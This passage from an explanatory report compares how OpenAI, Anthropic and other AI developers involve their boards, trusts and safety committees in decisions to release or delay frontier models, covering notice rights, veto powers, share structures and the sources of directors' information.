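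Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He was encouraged that the other committee members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders took the problem seriously. But he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That is sensible, but the committee's confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge the committee this way.

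A month later the committee received a letter from three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. Wang had seen a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, but said she saw it by accident and reported it within minutes.

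The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, so it isn't enough to judge whether the dismissals were justified. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, and said in the letter that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. If so, at least some directors now talk to safety staff directly, which D'Angelo's colleagues had complained about in 2023. Those conversations are useful to the board only while employees think it is safe to be candid.

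The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set clear rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI has acted on the first request. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced in November arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems.

Critics doubt that the committee has enough staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any dedicated staff for overseeing OpenAI Group. Asked about safety research at the trial, Bret Taylor described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The question partly explains his answer, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of an organisation whose directors can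 stop the Group's releases.

The directors also depend on the company's safety teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, a spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Jain. The two sides seem to agree on who does the work but not on whether those people still count as a team. It matters more to the committee whether somebody can still give it a complete picture of a model.

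A year after the restructuring, the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* marked OpenAI down on several subjects and judged that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Christiano's appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to two out of 11, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second. The site called the timing a publicity move, which is speculation, and Christiano's expertise is useful to the committee whatever the motive.

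Its complaint about conflicts of interest has more substance. Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, according to the site, and OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. D'Angelo was one of the committee's original members. Slower releases could reduce demand for chips, though a stake in a supplier doesn't prove that a director would approve an unsafe model. The site seems to be wrong about when the Preparedness team ended. It says this happened just before the Hugging Face incident, but the Financial Times put it afterwards.

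### Governance or operational involvement

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the committee has a "pretty active role" in the new structure, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That description is right, but an active role needn't be an operational one. A decision to hold back a release binds the executives, so it is governance in the sense start-up directors use. Nothing public suggests that the committee designs products, sets prices or picks launch dates. Executives build the model and choose to release it, and the directors decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough.

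The scope of the committee's authority could shift, because OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as an action "relating to safety and security". At an AI company almost anything might, including a training run, a government contract or the design of a test server. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the committee's few part-time members approved every such decision, they would be doing the executives' work, but if they only read summaries of finished models, they would have missed the trouble that led to Hugging Face. The directors can avoid both problems by agreeing on which events must be reported to them and voting only on the few that justify it.

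The committee has had the power to delay releases since 2024, and in that time OpenAI has grown into a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation. This gives little support to the claim that involved boards damage companies. But OpenAI might have grown faster without the delays, and nobody outside the company knows how much they hurt the business.

### What outsiders can check

The California memorandum is public, which makes the committee's main powers unusually clear for a private company. Kolter testified under oath. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract containing the approval right or the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions need the committee's consent.

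The attorneys general can see more than the public can. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI to supply the contract and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a separate Foundation committee on mission and strategy must be available twice a year. The attorneys general could find out whether the directors heard about the June warning, but they are not required to tell the public.

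The Group must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It had not published the first by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to include the dates and reasons for any delays, the committee's resources, and how the directors learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could disclose most of this without helping competitors or hackers. The four outside assessors may also help, but they examine models and safeguards, and their reports wouldn't show whether the directors had read them.

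A stock market listing may force OpenAI to disclose some of the answers. Investors will want to know who can stop the company from selling its most valuable products, and whether the committee's contractual rights will continue after it goes public.

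## How Anthropic and other AI developers involve their boards in releases

OpenAI gives a committee of directors the power to delay a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide on releases, and the company's written policy normally doesn't require it to tell the board until after the decision. Anthropic's unusual safeguard is that an outside trust, whose members own no shares in the company, chooses most of its directors.

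### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and created a special class of stock for it, Class T. The stock has no financial value to the trustees, but it lets them elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect was to rise in stages. That number has since reached a majority of the board.

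The trust has five seats, and four were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so the chief executive can't simply replace a trustee who asks difficult questions.

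The trust has the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), it had filled only three of those seats as of early October, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and his sister; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote if the six split evenly, so while the fourth seat stayed empty, the trust's directors could not have forced a delay that the other three opposed.

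Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering. The board therefore has no independent chair, as was true of OpenAI's in 2023.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can block a company decision. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the share-offering document denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The second account better describes most releases. The trustees can advise against a launch and replace directors who let it go ahead, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch that is only days away. The trustees have a direct veto in one situation,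 which the company's safety policy defines.

Since 2023, the trustees have also had a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the company. Such rights are normally meant for events like a merger, so this one probably doesn't cover every new model.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy.

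The process centres on a Risk Report, which covers what Anthropic's models can do, what safeguards they have and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and how it should affect model development and release. After approving the report, they must "promptly" send it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism.

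This rule gives directors good material, especially the internal criticism, which shows them where staff disagreed with the conclusion. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had to get that kind of information from screenshots. But directors receive the material after the decision, so the rule doesn't guarantee that they will be notified of a launch or consulted about it.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each launch. Each report describes its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on 31 March covers models as of 1 March, and Anthropic releases a modest upgrade on 2 March. The next report may not appear until the end of September, so under the policy, directors could wait almost seven months for a Risk Report covering the upgrade.

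The gap is shorter for a bigger advance. When Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't promise directors an early copy, so it doesn't guarantee them any notice before launch day, when they could read the analysis along with everyone else.

The board used to have a stronger right to advance notice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the board and the trust received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company went ahead with a release. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced those reports with the periodic ones. It wants the new reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model. Directors may well learn more from a careful report twice a year than from a hurried one before every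 launch, but they could have received both.

Anthropic's directors may still know about launches in advance. The chief executive and the president sit on the board and can mention a forthcoming model at any meeting, though the policy leaves that to their discretion.

### When the board and the trust must agree

The policy makes an exception for what it calls marginal risk. A company might admit that models like its own are dangerous but argue that releasing one more adds little danger because competitors already offer something similar. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the safety officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as an additional layer of oversight for special cases.

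The exception is well chosen because "everyone else is doing it" is the argument most likely to convince executives under commercial pressure, and a trustee with no shares has less reason to accept it. This is also the only decision the trust takes part in directly, rather than through the directors it has picked.

However, the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, including whether the argument played a "major role". An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could describe the competition as a minor consideration. That would be hard to do quietly, because at least 200 employees see the full report and the directors get it afterwards, though the model may already be out by then.

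The policy gives the board no other specific power to hold back a release, though the board can still order a halt. The board must also approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. It could therefore restore advance notice, though the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes.

The policy is also limited to catastrophic risks, so the Risk Reports might never mention a problem like the imagined chatbot's.

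### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed who elects its directors more than what those directors are told. The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders received a Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent, so they can't outvote the founders. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

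Before the listing, investors elected one director, who had a reason to ask questions and no job at the company to protect. Now the trust and the founders together elect the whole board, so the trust's choices matter more as a check on management.

The founders could also win a conflict with the trust. In the past, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering document as letting the founders overrule the trust under the new structure if the employees side with them. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. A dispute between the trust and the founders might therefore depend on the staff, as the fight over Sam Altman did at OpenAI, though Anthropic's employees would have formal votes, while OpenAI's threatened to resign.

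Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the founders hold so many votes. Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, so the trust's right to choose most of the board serves the purpose that this requirement serves at other listed companies.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems fair given the four trustees' careers. People who have run a central bank or a health charity know how to question an executive, and a physicist can follow a technical argument, but none of the four made a career of testing AI models. They can partly make up for this by hiring help. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

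### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also announced that the company was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

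By Reid Hoffman's standard, a six-week delay in a close race is easily costly enough to take to the board. But the announcement of the training delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided" and doesn't explain who "we" are. "We" could mean the executives or the whole board, and the announcement doesn't indicate whether the trustees were consulted or informed.

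The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't settle the matter either. It lets the chief executive and the safety officer make such a decision, and they need nobody's approval to be more careful than the rules require. It also commits Anthropic to brief the trust regularly on plans for training models. If the company kept that commitment, the trustees should have heard about the delay, though perhaps only after it began.

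The share offering gives another reason to think that the directors knew. Most of a company's directors have to sign the registration statement for a US share offering, and investors can sue them if it leaves out something important. Mowshowitz had read the October version to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. If executives had already decided on the delay when the shares went on sale, the directors had a strong personal interest in being told. If executives decided afterwards, the company was changing its plans within days of listing, which most boards would expect to discuss.

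A delay that executives choose themselves is a poor test of a board's power, since nobody had to overrule them. A better test will come when they want to resume releasing models. They can decide that the filters are good enough without asking the board, but if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the directors and the trustees must both agree.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

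Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all develop their models inside listed companies, whose boards oversee far more than AI. The board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is also responsible for a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube, and the board of SpaceX, xAI's parent, is responsible for rockets and satellites. A new model might reach these boards as one item in a long review of the business, and a vote on each model would make little sense.

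The companies' safety frameworks from 2025 placed release decisions well below the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned internal councils, including one for the safety of highly capable AI, to review models that had reached its danger thresholds. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, had a leadership team decide whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each main type of danger, such as cyberattacks.

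These documents all predate SB 53's disclosure rules on internal governance, so later versions may give directors a larger role. A council or a risk owner can be a good check on a product team, but unless someone has to report their conclusions to the directors, the directors will be no better informed than OpenAI's were by its Deployment Safety Board in 2023.

Founders' voting power also affects how easily a board can oppose a release. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public, according to the business reporter Cory Weinberg. Both men are also chief executives. A director who wanted to hold back a model against Zuckerberg's wishes would be opposing the person who can vote them off the board. Anthropic's founders cannot vote out the directors whom the trust elects.

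In the table, "not established" means that the 2025 frameworks described above leave the point open, not that the company is keeping the answer secret.

| Company | Who decides on a release? | Does the board get notice? | Can the board delay it? | Does the company disclose when the board uses that power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not guaranteed. It gets Risk Reports after executives approve them. | By its general authority. It must also approve the Risk Report, as must the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role. | The policy doesn't require it. |
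| OpenAI | Executives, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee | Yes, through the committee, for major models | Yes | Not routinely. The committee's chair revealed two formal requests in court. |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Internal councils reviewed the riskiest models under the 2025 framework | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | A leadership team, under the 2025 framework | Not established | Not established | Not established |
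| xAI (SpaceX) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Where directors get their information

OpenAI's rules give directors more power over a particular release than Anthropic's do, but Anthropic's give them more information between releases. Much of that information still passes through management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send the Risk Reports to the board after approving their conclusions. If the officer disagreed with the chief executive, the directors would benefit a lot from hearing it directly, but Anthropic's policy doesn't give the officer a separate way to report to the board.

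Staff reports are a better independent source. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update that includes complaints the company could not substantiate, so management can't filter out the ones it has dismissed. If a complaint proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

When a complaint concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive. Those can go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer but probably does report to the chief executive. Mira Murati's concerns in 2023 were about OpenAI's chief executive, and a similar complaint at Anthropic could first go to one of the chief executive's subordinates.

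The safety officer also reviews major contracts, including partnerships to deploy Anthropic's models. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India surprised OpenAI's directors. The contract review is a good time to ask who will tell the board about a partner's launch, though Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to ask.

Outside evaluators could give directors an assessment of a model that the company's executives didn't write. Anthropic has begun giving some evaluators access similar to an employee's. Under the policy, formal outside reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the directors see the report. That would be an improvement when the board has to vote, since it may now have to vote without the reviewers' opinion.

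The trust has the best access of anyone outside management. It gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and Weinberg reports, from an unnamed source, that trustees often attend board meetings. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive confides most readily in people who can't take over a decision, and the trustees usually can't. But they can pass what they learn to directors who can, and whom the trustees can remove. How well this works depends on how often trustees and directors talk, and the policy has no rule about that.
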